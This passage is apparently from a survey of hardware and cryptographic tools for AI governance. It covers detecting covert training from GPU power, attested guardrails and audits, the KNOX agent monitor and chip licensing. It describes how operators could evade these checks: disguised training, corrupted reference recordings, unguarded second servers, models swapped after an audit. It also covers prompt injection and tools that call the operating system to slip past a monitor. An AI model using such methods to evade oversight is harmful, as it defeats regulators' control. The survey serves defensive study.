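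They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways: breaking up the optimizer update, slowing the job down, mixing training with decoy inference, and doing that mixing while training only a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught the first three at least 99% of the time, even when its training examples did not include the method being tested. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time. The same general approach was also the hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to catch, because the telltale update takes up only about 1% of the recording.

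Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for a single short, deep drop in power with the right frequencies. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings of ordinary work, but it caused some on recordings they had kept out of this tuning. They also devised the rule after seeing the disguise, so an operator would probably design the next one to avoid such a drop.

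Disguise reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so processing the same number of tokens would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. At the upper end, 10,000 chips would do the work of about 3,100. Although the disguise is only software, it slows every chip, so the loss counts towards c, the cost per chip in the earlier break-even formula.

The probe would make forged telemetry useless, but the verifier would need access to the building, a probe for each chip and some way to stop the operator from interfering with the probes. The equipment could be simpler than in the experiment, because accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when the researchers kept one reading in 256. A slower probe might also reassure operators, because attackers have used similar measurements to recover the structure and weights of models.

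### Comparing the work with a declaration

The inference in these recordings involved only reading prompts, not generating answers, so it was unclear how the classifier would handle a chip that serves real users. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two versions of the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new H200 recordings made with the same type of probe. The version built with examples of disguised training flagged every window of honest prompt reading as training. The version built without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it completely missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. A regulator could not have predicted either result from the 97% accuracy.

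Kimpson proposes that the verifier check whether a chip is doing only what the operator declared, rather than whether it is training. The verifier records the current the chip draws during the declared work, and software learns that pattern and flags anything else. The software needs no examples of disguised work, so an operator cannot evade it just by inventing a new disguise and must instead make the hidden work resemble the declared work.

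In 23.4 hours of recordings, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. During a day of testing, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. But the model had only 168 million parameters, the disguises were not adapted to the detector, and the tests did not include the small add-on training that had caused the most trouble in the other studies.

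The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Inspectors will notice if they forget to record a type of declared work, because the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip does that work. But if the operator manages to train during the recording, the monitor can treat hidden training as normal without any sign of a problem. In one test, the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold included about 90 seconds of training, which was enough to hide a later covert run completely.

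Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they make the recording. They can also occasionally run known training to see whether the monitor reacts, but this is not a complete test, because the corrupted monitor still flagged ordinary training more than 99% of the time while missing the disguised run. Recordings from a single day are not enough either, because a reference made from them flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

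An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which could be a video-rendering job. The operator then has to explain it, much as a state has to explain an anomaly to nuclear inspectors. The monitor suits an agreement under which operators declare all their work, but not a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when covert training is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training covertly, and checks one 30-second window from each with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. That classifier flagged 98.9% of windows with training (its recall) and 3.06% of windows without it (its false-positive rate). At those rates, it would flag about 99 of the chips that are training covertly and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three-quarters of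 the flags would be false alarms.

| | Training covertly | Not training | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 303 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,597 | 9,598 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The regulator finds 99 of the 100 covert chips but also gets 303 false alarms, so three out of four alarms are false. With only ten covert chips, about 97% of the alarms would be false. If all 100 operators used the disguise that the classifier caught 43% of the time, the regulator would find about 43 of the chips and still get 303 false alarms.

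Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more covert training through. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 1% just to make half the alarms correct. The actual rate in a data centre could be higher or lower than 3.06%, because it depends on which legitimate jobs the chips run. Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers that handle many users at once, for example, although these are common.

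Kimpson's monitor has a similar problem. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate for busy chips is very uncertain, because the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of about six an hour per chip.

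### What longer observation can repair

The regulator can check the 402 flagged chips again. If the errors in the two windows are independent, 98 covert chips and only about nine honest ones will fail the second check. A third check would leave almost no false alarms.

Over a longer period, the regulator should count alarms rather than act on each one. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a compliant chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and a regulator that acted on any single alarm would accuse everyone. In one hour, which has 120 windows, a compliant chip would cause about four alarms and a chip that was training without disguise would cause about 119. Disguised training that the classifier caught in only 43% of windows would still cause about 51. A regulator that investigated any chip with more than 20 alarms an hour would easily find the disguised training.

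But errors in successive windows are unlikely to be independent, because the chip is usually still doing the same job. A false-positive rate of 3.06% could mean that the classifier occasionally misjudges every honest chip, or that 3% of honest chips spend all day on jobs that look like training. In the second case, the same 303 chips would fail every check, and watching them for longer would only make the regulator more confident in a mistake. The regulator would need different evidence, such as the operator's explanation of the job and a chance to run the same job on another chip and compare the traces.

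A detector that looks for repetition can also miss well-disguised training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre and designed a detector that tracks the repeating power pattern of training even as its speed drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight types of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid a large share of runs. The strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows.

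They then watched 200 simulated runs with this disguise for 24 hours each, combining the evidence from successive windows. The detector caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised false alarms in 3 of 2,000 simulated days without the hidden run. But for 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have caught them. Repeated checks help only if the classifier flags a disguised run noticeably more often than honest work.

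Here too, the disguise required extra computation. In tests on a small language model, it took 93% more to reach the same quality. A few operators could avoid detection for as long as they liked, but they would need almost twice the computing power.

Observing the chip for longer does not correct falsified counters or a corrupted reference recording, since both keep producing the same wrong answer. A short forbidden job may also finish before the verifier has observed enough. Training a frontier model usually takes weeks, so a one-day delay would matter little, but adapting an existing model for a harmful purpose can take much less time.

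### From a few chips to a large cluster

Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips. Kimpson tested one chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, while Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight in a single server. Large runs may be easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several GPUs, perhaps because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The power signal should also be stronger. When 10,000 chips speed up and slow down together, their total power swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's, whereas unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about 100-fold.

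A single meter for the building also avoids much of the base-rate problem, because the verifier checks one signal instead of 10,000. The meter must take at least two readings a second. Averaging the readings over a full second blurs the rhythm, and in the simulation detection fell to about a third. However, a single meter cannot show which chips are responsible, and if the rules permit small training runs in the same building, their rhythms appear in the signal too.

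The encouraging results at this scale come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their model on published power measurements, but had to design the inference part themselves and did not check it against real data. Large inference jobs might look more like training than they assumed. A company that processes millions of documents overnight may run the same steps in a steady cycle across many chips. Such a job could cause false alarms for weeks.

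Batteries in the building may also hide the signal. Grid operators dislike the rapid power swings of large training runs, so data centres have an innocent reason to install batteries that smooth them. A meter on the grid side of such a battery might record an almost constant load. The verifier could place the meter between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the power swings. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to be closer to the chips, which again means more equipment to install and protect.

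Changes in how companies train models could cause more difficulty than size. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training then reinforces the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and a developer can do it on different chips from those that update the model. Neither of the two studies that classify training lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. A classifier would be correct to label the chips producing attempts as running inference, even though their output is used for training. A rule on training therefore has to state whether this work counts as training, and if it does, the verifier needs to know where the chips send their results.

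## Proving that a safety check ran on a model's output

Even if a regulator knows that a chip is doing inference, telemetry reveals little about what the model tells its users. The chip draws about the same power whether a chatbot is explaining photosynthesis or how to make a nerve agent. Companies use guardrails to block dangerous answers, but outsiders usually have only the company's word that the guardrails were running.

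A regulator could confirm that a safety check ran by reading users' conversations, but this would seriously compromise their privacy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests regulating the process instead, by requiring every request to pass through filters inside a TEE. The regulator would check signed evidence about the software without seeing what anyone wrote.

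### One request through Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for AI agents, models that use tools and act on someone's behalf. The adversary is a developer who advertises a guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs an altered version. Users can inspect the guardrail's public code but not the agent, whose instructions are the developer's trade secret.

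In the paper's example, a user asks a Telegram bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. Before any question arrives, the developer starts an enclave (a TEE's protected area) on Amazon's cloud and loads a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The enclave computes the wrapper's hash before the developer loads the private agent, so the agent does not affect the hash.

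The wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model, so it handles every input, tool call and reply, and can block any that break the guardrail's rules. In the full design, the wrapper hashes the question and answer together, and the enclave signs this hash along with a hash of the wrapper itself.

The user's software then checks that Amazon's signature is valid, that the wrapper's hash matches the published code, and that the other hash matches the question and answer on the screen. If all three checks pass, the user knows that this answer to this question passed through this guardrail. The user still has to trust Amazon, whose systems measure the wrapper and protect the signing keys.

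The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the result shows only that the researchers implemented them correctly.

The tests covered two guardrails. With Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the measured stages add up to about 3.5 seconds per reply, compared with 2.5 seconds outside an enclave. With a fact-checker that searches the web, they add up to 22.9 seconds instead of 17.9. Signing accounts for only about 0.1 seconds, and most of the extra time comes from encryption and from relaying network traffic into the enclave. The enclave server cost about $138 a month, 18.5 times as much as a basic server at $7.50. The added expense would be minor for a company but might deter a hobbyist who runs a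 free bot.

This overhead is low partly because no large model ran in the enclave. The wrapper called both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard over the internet, on other companies' servers. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard's verdict, but not that the other company ran Llama Guard. The Telegram version also signs only the reply, not the question. A dishonest developer could take a genuine "Yes, that dose is safe" about one drug and present it, with a valid proof, as the answer to a question about another.

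Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Suppose a service handles a million requests, 10,000 of which would produce unsafe replies. At that rate the guardrail stops 5,400 of them, and the other 4,600 go out with valid proofs. If the operator also answers 100,000 requests on a server without the guardrail, the proofs from the first server do not reveal that the second one exists. The evidence a regulator needs depends on the claim:

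| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The check ran on this output | A signed statement that ties the guardrail to the question and answer |
| This output is safe | Tests of how often the guardrail misses unsafe outputs of this kind |
| No unchecked output exists | Control over every copy of the model, or over every chip that could run one |

### Tying a model to a test it took

A user may also want to know how the model behind the answer did in a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove this when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. The threat model also includes attackers who control the network or the server, even with physical access, but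 not attackers who shut the service down.

The developer and the auditor each verify an enclave, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When the developer offers the model to users, a new enclave hashes the model it receives and runs it only if the hash matches the audited one. Every reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer. If the answer is harmful, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

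The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. The researchers compressed the model to fit and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The two versions produced similar shares of toxic outputs, 2.4% and 2.6% respectively.

The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU outside an enclave.) Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Nvidia's more recent figure of up to 98% of normal speed suggests that the enclave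 itself now adds much less overhead.

An audit score measures a model's average behaviour on a test, so it is weak evidence about any single reply. Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a safety check ran on a particular reply, but it doesn't measure the model's quality. A service could use both, and the same enclave could sign both.

### Recording each action of an agent

An agent may do harm before it gives an answer, for example by emailing a private file to a stranger. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that checks and records each action an agent takes. They intended it for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies test AI systems under supervision before releasing them.

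KNOX assumes that the adversary controls outside content the agent reads, such as a web page with hidden instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). It also treats the software that manages the server as untrusted. But it assumes that the agent's models come from trusted public sources, and it does not cover physical attacks.

A planner model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside content. It writes a policy that lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions they need, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. A monitor compares each action with the policy before allowing it. Most of these comparisons are exact, but a language model has to judge whether sharing data would break a privacy law.

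The monitor records every action and verdict in a chain of hashes, each of which depends on the one before. Removing or reordering an entry changes the final hash, so one hardware signature can cover the whole run.

The researchers tested KNOX on an Intel server with an H100, using 400 test cases, three open-weight models as agents and simulated tools that returned placeholder replies. The exact comparisons blocked every violation and allowed every permitted action, as expected, since an action either matches the policy or doesn't. The judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it failed to allow 4–10% of the lawful ones. Checking and signing added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the enclave, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

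A compromised tool can also bypass the monitor by calling the operating system directly. In a test of 100 cases that included such calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%. Filters in the operating system stopped the rest, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware's signed report does not by itself show that the filters were in place. They suggest measuring the filters too, but leave this to future work.

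A fixed plan suits a sandbox, where the regulator can use the share of blocked actions to measure how often the agent departs from the plan. It would frustrate users more in a product. If a user asks an agent to book a table and the restaurant is full, KNOX would block a sensible attempt to book the one next door unless the planner had allowed for it.

### Which services offer attested inference

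Most companies use AI models through a cloud service, so they can get proofs like these only if the service supports them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the earlier survey of hardware controls, examined four providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026 and found that none offered attested inference through the interface customers use to send requests. Google and Amazon rent out the necessary hardware, so a developer can build an attested service on it, but their own model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not use it to attest inference.

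Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that providers could close it in two to three years. The survey left out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that it mainly resells OpenAI's models, and so missed a relevant service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure runs language models in a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has since added confidential computing to its own service. Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that the company plans to publish the software so that auditors can examine it.

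| Service | What it offers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No confidential inference documented in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | No confidential inference documented in May 2026, although it has published a design |
| Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock | No attested inference in May 2026, but customers can rent suitable hardware and build their own |
| Microsoft Azure | Confidential inference with a public list of approved versions |
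| Cohere Model Vault | Confidential inference since September 2026 |
| Private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil | In production, to keep users' data from the provider |

Outsiders cannot examine all of these equally well. *OpenPcc* (2026), for example, describes the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify.

A provider that cannot read its customers' conversations cannot check them for misuse, so a regulator would want the guardrail to be part of the attested software. Ansari found no provider that attached a certificate to each output showing which model and input had produced it, and none of the four providers signed the results of safety evaluations. Ansari estimated that such output certificates were five to ten years away, but that may be too pessimistic, since the research prototypes already sign individual replies.

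### A second route without the guardrail

Proof-of-Guardrail can protect users from a dishonest developer if they insist on a proof. It prevents deliberate misuse only if the operator doesn't also run the model on a server without the guardrail, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon will prefer that server.

One way to close this gap is to encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to an enclave running the approved guardrail, much as cloud customers already release keys after attestation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that lets a model's owner set the conditions for access and withdraw it later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it uses synthetic attestation data, and the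 standard's 91 tests don't include GPU verification.

This arrangement makes sense when the model's owner and the operator are different companies, such as an AI developer and a foreign cloud provider. It does not restrain the developer, who already has the unencrypted weights, and it cannot work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An operator with a stolen attestation key could still obtain the weights, and withdrawing access afterwards would not erase their copy.

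Key release also makes customers dependent on the key service. Servers that restart while the service is down cannot load their models, and whoever controls the service can cut off a customer.

KNOX's chain of hashes reveals whether someone has removed an action from a recorded run, but an operator can run the agent without KNOX and record nothing. If the operator has its own copy of the weights, a regulator can rule out unchecked outputs only by accounting for the chips that could run the model.

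### A model altered after its audit

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for an audit and then serve a different one. Ansari cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can disable a model's safety training. A signed audit result would still be genuine after such a change, so the user also needs proof of which model produced the reply. Attestable Audits provides that proof by comparing hashes before the model runs.

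Customers sometimes receive a different model from the one they requested. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that tests attested inference providers every day, reports that on 5 May 2026 a provider silently replaced a DeepSeek model with one from Qwen. A client program detected the swap by comparing the model's name with the one requested. A dishonest provider could defeat this check by keeping the name and changing the weights, and only a hash of the weights would reveal the change.

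The hash of the weights does not cover the system prompt, which can make the same model behave very differently. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that signs the system prompt with the model, inputs and output. The design also has a second model check each output for leaks of private information, and signs the verdict with that output, so an operator cannot attach a favourable verdict to a different one.

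Attestable Audits lets a developer audit a compressed model but deploy the full version, with signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. That doesn't prove the two behave alike. In the prototype, their scores on general knowledge differed by 7.5 percentage points, although differences in other settings also contributed. A strict regulator would audit the exact version that users receive.

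The drawback is that every update then needs a new audit. If 500 prompts used 150,000 tokens in total, the prototype would need almost 23 hours and about $9 to process them. At the speed of the GPU in the same study, the job would take about 12 minutes. Automated tests are therefore practical to repeat after every update, but an audit that takes human experts weeks is not.

### A weak guardrail or lenient settings

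Even a genuine guardrail may block very little. Google's filter has five threshold settings for each of four types of harm, according to Ansari. If a developer chose the most permissive settings, a proof that the filter had run would be accurate but nearly useless. OpenAI offers its filter as a separate service, so developers have to call it themselves and could ignore the result.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the settings are part of the wrapper's hash, so an expert can examine them. Most users won't, and Jin and colleagues expect them to rely on the research community's judgement of which guardrails are good enough. A regulator could also make that judgement by testing guardrails and publishing the hashes of approved versions with their settings.

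Stricter guardrails make a service slower or less useful. In the tests, 41% of the examples that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe were actually safe, and a lower threshold would normally catch more unsafe text but also raise more false alarms. The fact-checker did better, catching 81% of false statements, but it took 16 seconds per reply even outside an enclave.

Publishing the guardrail's code also helps a dishonest developer, who can experiment in private until false or harmful text gets through, then build that wording into the secret agent. The paper's example is a financial news bot that gives false advice with a valid proof, but the researchers did not measure how often such attacks would succeed. An auditor could instead approve a secret guardrail and publish only its hash, much as Attestable Audits keeps its test questions secret. Users would then have to trust the auditor's judgement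 of code they cannot read.

The private agent might also attack the wrapper directly, for example by running commands inside the enclave to switch off the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code. This would exclude developers whose agents depend on their own programs.

### Tools that act outside the enclave

An enclave protects only what happens inside it. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an agent in an Amazon enclave but uses Anthropic's Claude as the agent's model. The attestation correctly identifies the agent's software, but every prompt leaves the enclave for Anthropic's servers. Safety checks have the same limit. A wrapper can approve a request to run a program on another computer but cannot detect whether that computer ran a different one. KNOX likewise records what a tool returned, but the record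 does not prove that the result is true.

A wrapper can confirm which server it is connected to by accepting only that server's certificate. *πCreds* (2026) uses services called oracles to bring online data into an enclave. These methods can help show where information came from, but a genuine website can still contain false statements or hidden instructions.

The most useful step would be to move the agent's model and the guardrail into a GPU enclave, which would remove the two outside services that the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype depended on. The developer would have to rent a suitable GPU and could use only models whose weights it has, which excludes GPT-5.1.

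Tools that send email, buy goods or move money have to act outside the enclave to be useful. For these, the guardrail has to check the request before it leaves, as KNOX does, and a stricter policy lets the agent do less. An operator can also feed an approved answer into another program that the guardrail does not monitor.

### Proofs that nobody checks

In the Telegram demonstration, the bot's reply includes a short summary with a line stating that the TEE has been verified. A bot running without a TEE could print the same line. To check whether the line is true, the user has to obtain the full signed document and verify it with separate software, which few people will do during a chat.

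Even software written for verification may not check properly. *Is private inference real yet?* found that a verification tool from the provider Phala decoded signed statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking their signatures. Another provider, Venice, left all the standard verification steps out of its published instructions for AI agents.

The site also found that some models offered through the provider RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in to the protected machine. The script that enabled the login was part of the attested software, so the hash was correct. Only someone who read the code behind the hash would have discovered the problem. A production version without the login existed, but the provider had not switched to it by 5 May 2026.

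In the site's snapshot from that month, only one of 22 listed models passed every automatic test. Several of the others failed only because the service did not respond or no longer offered the model, so this result overstates the security problem. But it shows that customers could not assume a provider advertising attested inference would supply complete evidence on a given day.

Client software can solve most of this by checking the proof automatically and refusing to connect if the check fails. Verification took about 5 milliseconds in Proof-of-Guardrail's tests, so users would not notice it. Maintenance is a larger burden, because the hash changes whenever the provider updates its software. One client for the provider Near AI stops working after such a change until reviewers approve the new version. If updates come every day, reviewers may start approving them without reading the code.

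Automatic checks help users who want the guardrail. A regulator worried about users who don't want it has to look for unguarded services itself, for example by posing as a customer and checking whether every reply has a valid proof. This could expose a second, unguarded route to the model that is open to the public, but probably not one the operator reserves for a few trusted customers or its own work.

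## Requiring a licence for the chip to run

A regulator that learns a company is running a forbidden model on servers kept for its own use may have no way to shut them down if they are abroad or hidden. Under offline licensing, each chip would hold an allowance of work that falls as it runs, and the chip would stop or slow down when the allowance reaches zero. Only a licence, a small file that the regulator signs for that one chip, could refill the allowance.

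Because the chip needs a licence to run, the scheme doesn't depend on a shut-off message, which a smuggler could block by unplugging a network cable. The method is called offline because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that owners of chips with no internet access could email the chips' ID numbers to the regulator.

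An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 30 days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so a 30-day allowance at full speed is about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. Real jobs rarely run at full speed, and if the chip counted operations, a job running at 40% of full speed could use the same allowance for 75 days.

Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, so a licence covers running time, whatever the job. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed, the 10^15 cycles in Petrie's sample licence would last almost a week. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy, memory transfers and multiplications. Metering these would let a regulator ration training more tightly than other work, but the operator could then make the allowance last longer by disguising the job.

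### What the chip checks

In Petrie's design, a chip that has just started, or has used up its allowance, looks for a licence in its memory and makes three main checks:

1. The licence must name this chip, so that an operator cannot use one licence on thousands of chips.
2. Its number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so that the operator cannot load the same one twice.
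3. Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the chip's firmware, so that the operator cannot write its own licences.

If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance and starts counting down. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. An operator can store several licences in advance so work continues without a pause.

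The regulator has to decide how much work each licence allows. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, so a regulator that stopped renewing monthly licences could be too late to prevent a large training run. With daily licences, the same chips could perform only about 3.5 × 10^23 more operations after the regulator stopped renewing.

Stored licences add to the delay. An operator with twelve monthly licences for each chip could keep running its chips for a year after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for signed evidence from each chip that it has used its old ones.

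### Slowing the chip to 1%

A chip without a licence can slow down instead of stopping. In the version that RAND described in 2024, its performance falls to 1% of normal. An H100 would drop from 10^15 to 10^13 operations a second, and a month's work would take more than eight years. A smuggler with 10,000 chips whose licences had expired would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. An honest operator whose renewal is late could still save unfinished work.

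RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, a scheme in which Intel sold server processors with some circuits locked. These circuits sped up tasks such as encryption and database searches, and customers could unlock them with a single payment or pay according to use. Ansari repeats RAND's description of the scheme as commercially viable, but that now looks out of date. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the supporting code on 10 November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes this and the removal of most of the documentation as strong signs that Intel has abandoned the scheme. Customers had complained about paying extra for circuits already inside processors they owned.

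Intel On Demand shows that a large chipmaker can build licence checks into a product and sell it, but it is weak evidence that such checks would hold against a determined owner. The processor did its ordinary work without a licence, so a customer who broke the lock gained only some extra features, whereas someone who unlocked a smuggled AI chip would gain the use of the whole chip.

### The firmware design

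Petrie's 2024 design needs no new circuits. The chip must have secure boot, protection against reverting to older firmware, and a small memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The task is probably simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining was for Nvidia, because the firmware doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing. But two years later, Ansari's survey found no working prototype.

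The design has the same single points of failure as all signed firmware. A stolen signing key, an employee who signs an altered version, or one faulty release could remove the licence check from many chips. Physical attacks on the meter or on the circuit that halts the chip are also possible, though Petrie expects them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

The memory that records used licences is another weak point, because an operator who can restore it to an earlier state can make the chip accept an old licence again. Petrie suggests recording each licence in the chip's fuses, which cannot be reset, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit and 100 are spare, a chip that lasts five years can have one licence every 18 days. In the simplest version, the chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it is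 switched off, so it needs a new licence each time. A chip that restarts every week would use up 100 bits in less than two years. The regulator might therefore have to issue longer licences than it would like.

Smugglers would never install the update on chips they already hold, because they have no reason to. Honest owners may also need a reason, so Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports.

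### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which Petrie published in September 2025, describes a much more secure design. It spreads small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block holds its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each also does a simple but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. A block without an allowance stops doing its part, and the chip's calculations fail.

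To defeat the design physically, an attacker would have to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attack on each one independently has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of defeating every block is about one in 22,000.

Attempts to defeat the blocks are not independent if all the blocks contain the same mistake. Petrie therefore suggests putting several types of block on one chip, some using different methods of cryptography and others using none. This protects against an error in one type, but not against someone who steals the keys used to sign licences.

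The blocks need little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against physical attacks, based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where that protection takes up space, power and design effort. If it made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the H100's transistors, which a chipmaker would notice, but 1,000 would take up only 0.5%. Protecting the blocks would therefore take more resources, but the objection doesn't rule out the design. A chipmaker would have to test whether fewer, stronger blocks are harder to defeat than many weak ones.

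To prevent licences from being reused, Petrie has each block generate a new 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner passes to the regulator. The regulator then signs a licence that is valid only for that number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10^-25. An attacker could still try to interfere with the generator so that it repeats numbers. To counter this, Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness and including some blocks that use a permanent counter instead of a random number.

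An operator might also try to bypass the blocks by writing a program that uses only circuits no block controls. The remedy is to audit the chip's layout before production and make sure every route for data or calculation passes through several blocks.

Petrie's main type of block stores no secret, so it cannot prove which chip it is on. An approved company could send the regulator numbers from smuggled chips and leave one of its own chips idle for each smuggled one. The regulator could prevent this by also requiring attestation from the chip, but that brings back the risk of stolen keys.

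| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded design (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it can cover | Existing chips with suitable security features, once the owner installs an update | Only new chips that contain the blocks |
| How it rejects a used licence | The chip remembers the highest number it has accepted | Each licence answers a new random number |
| After a power cut | The chip can load a stored licence | Every block needs a new licence |
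| Main weakness | A flaw in one piece of firmware or memory | A flaw that all the blocks share, or stolen signing keys |

Petrie originally hoped that chipmakers could start with firmware and move to better hardware later, using the same licences throughout. The embedded design makes this harder, because a regulator cannot issue its licences before the blocks have produced their numbers. The 2024 paper describes a variant in which the chip sends a random number each time it starts. A regulator that expects to change designs could begin with that variant, but the chips would then have to contact the regulator more often.

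### The dispute over backdoors

Critics call a licence requirement a kill switch (a feature that lets someone disable a device remotely) or a backdoor (a built-in way around the owner's security). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure for every system that relies on the chip. Reber considers the comparison with remote wipe on phones unfair because phone owners choose whether to use that feature. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (August 2025) quotes the company as saying, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

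A licence requirement need not be secret, since a government could publish both the rule and the design. But Reber is right that it differs from the phone example, because a licence check can never meet Nvidia's standard of optional software under the user's control. An owner who could turn the check off would do so whenever it got in the way.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group, argues that an attacker who found a flaw in the licensing mechanism might be able to disable every chip that has it. Those would include chips used by American and allied customers, among them armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure. The group also expects foreign buyers to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

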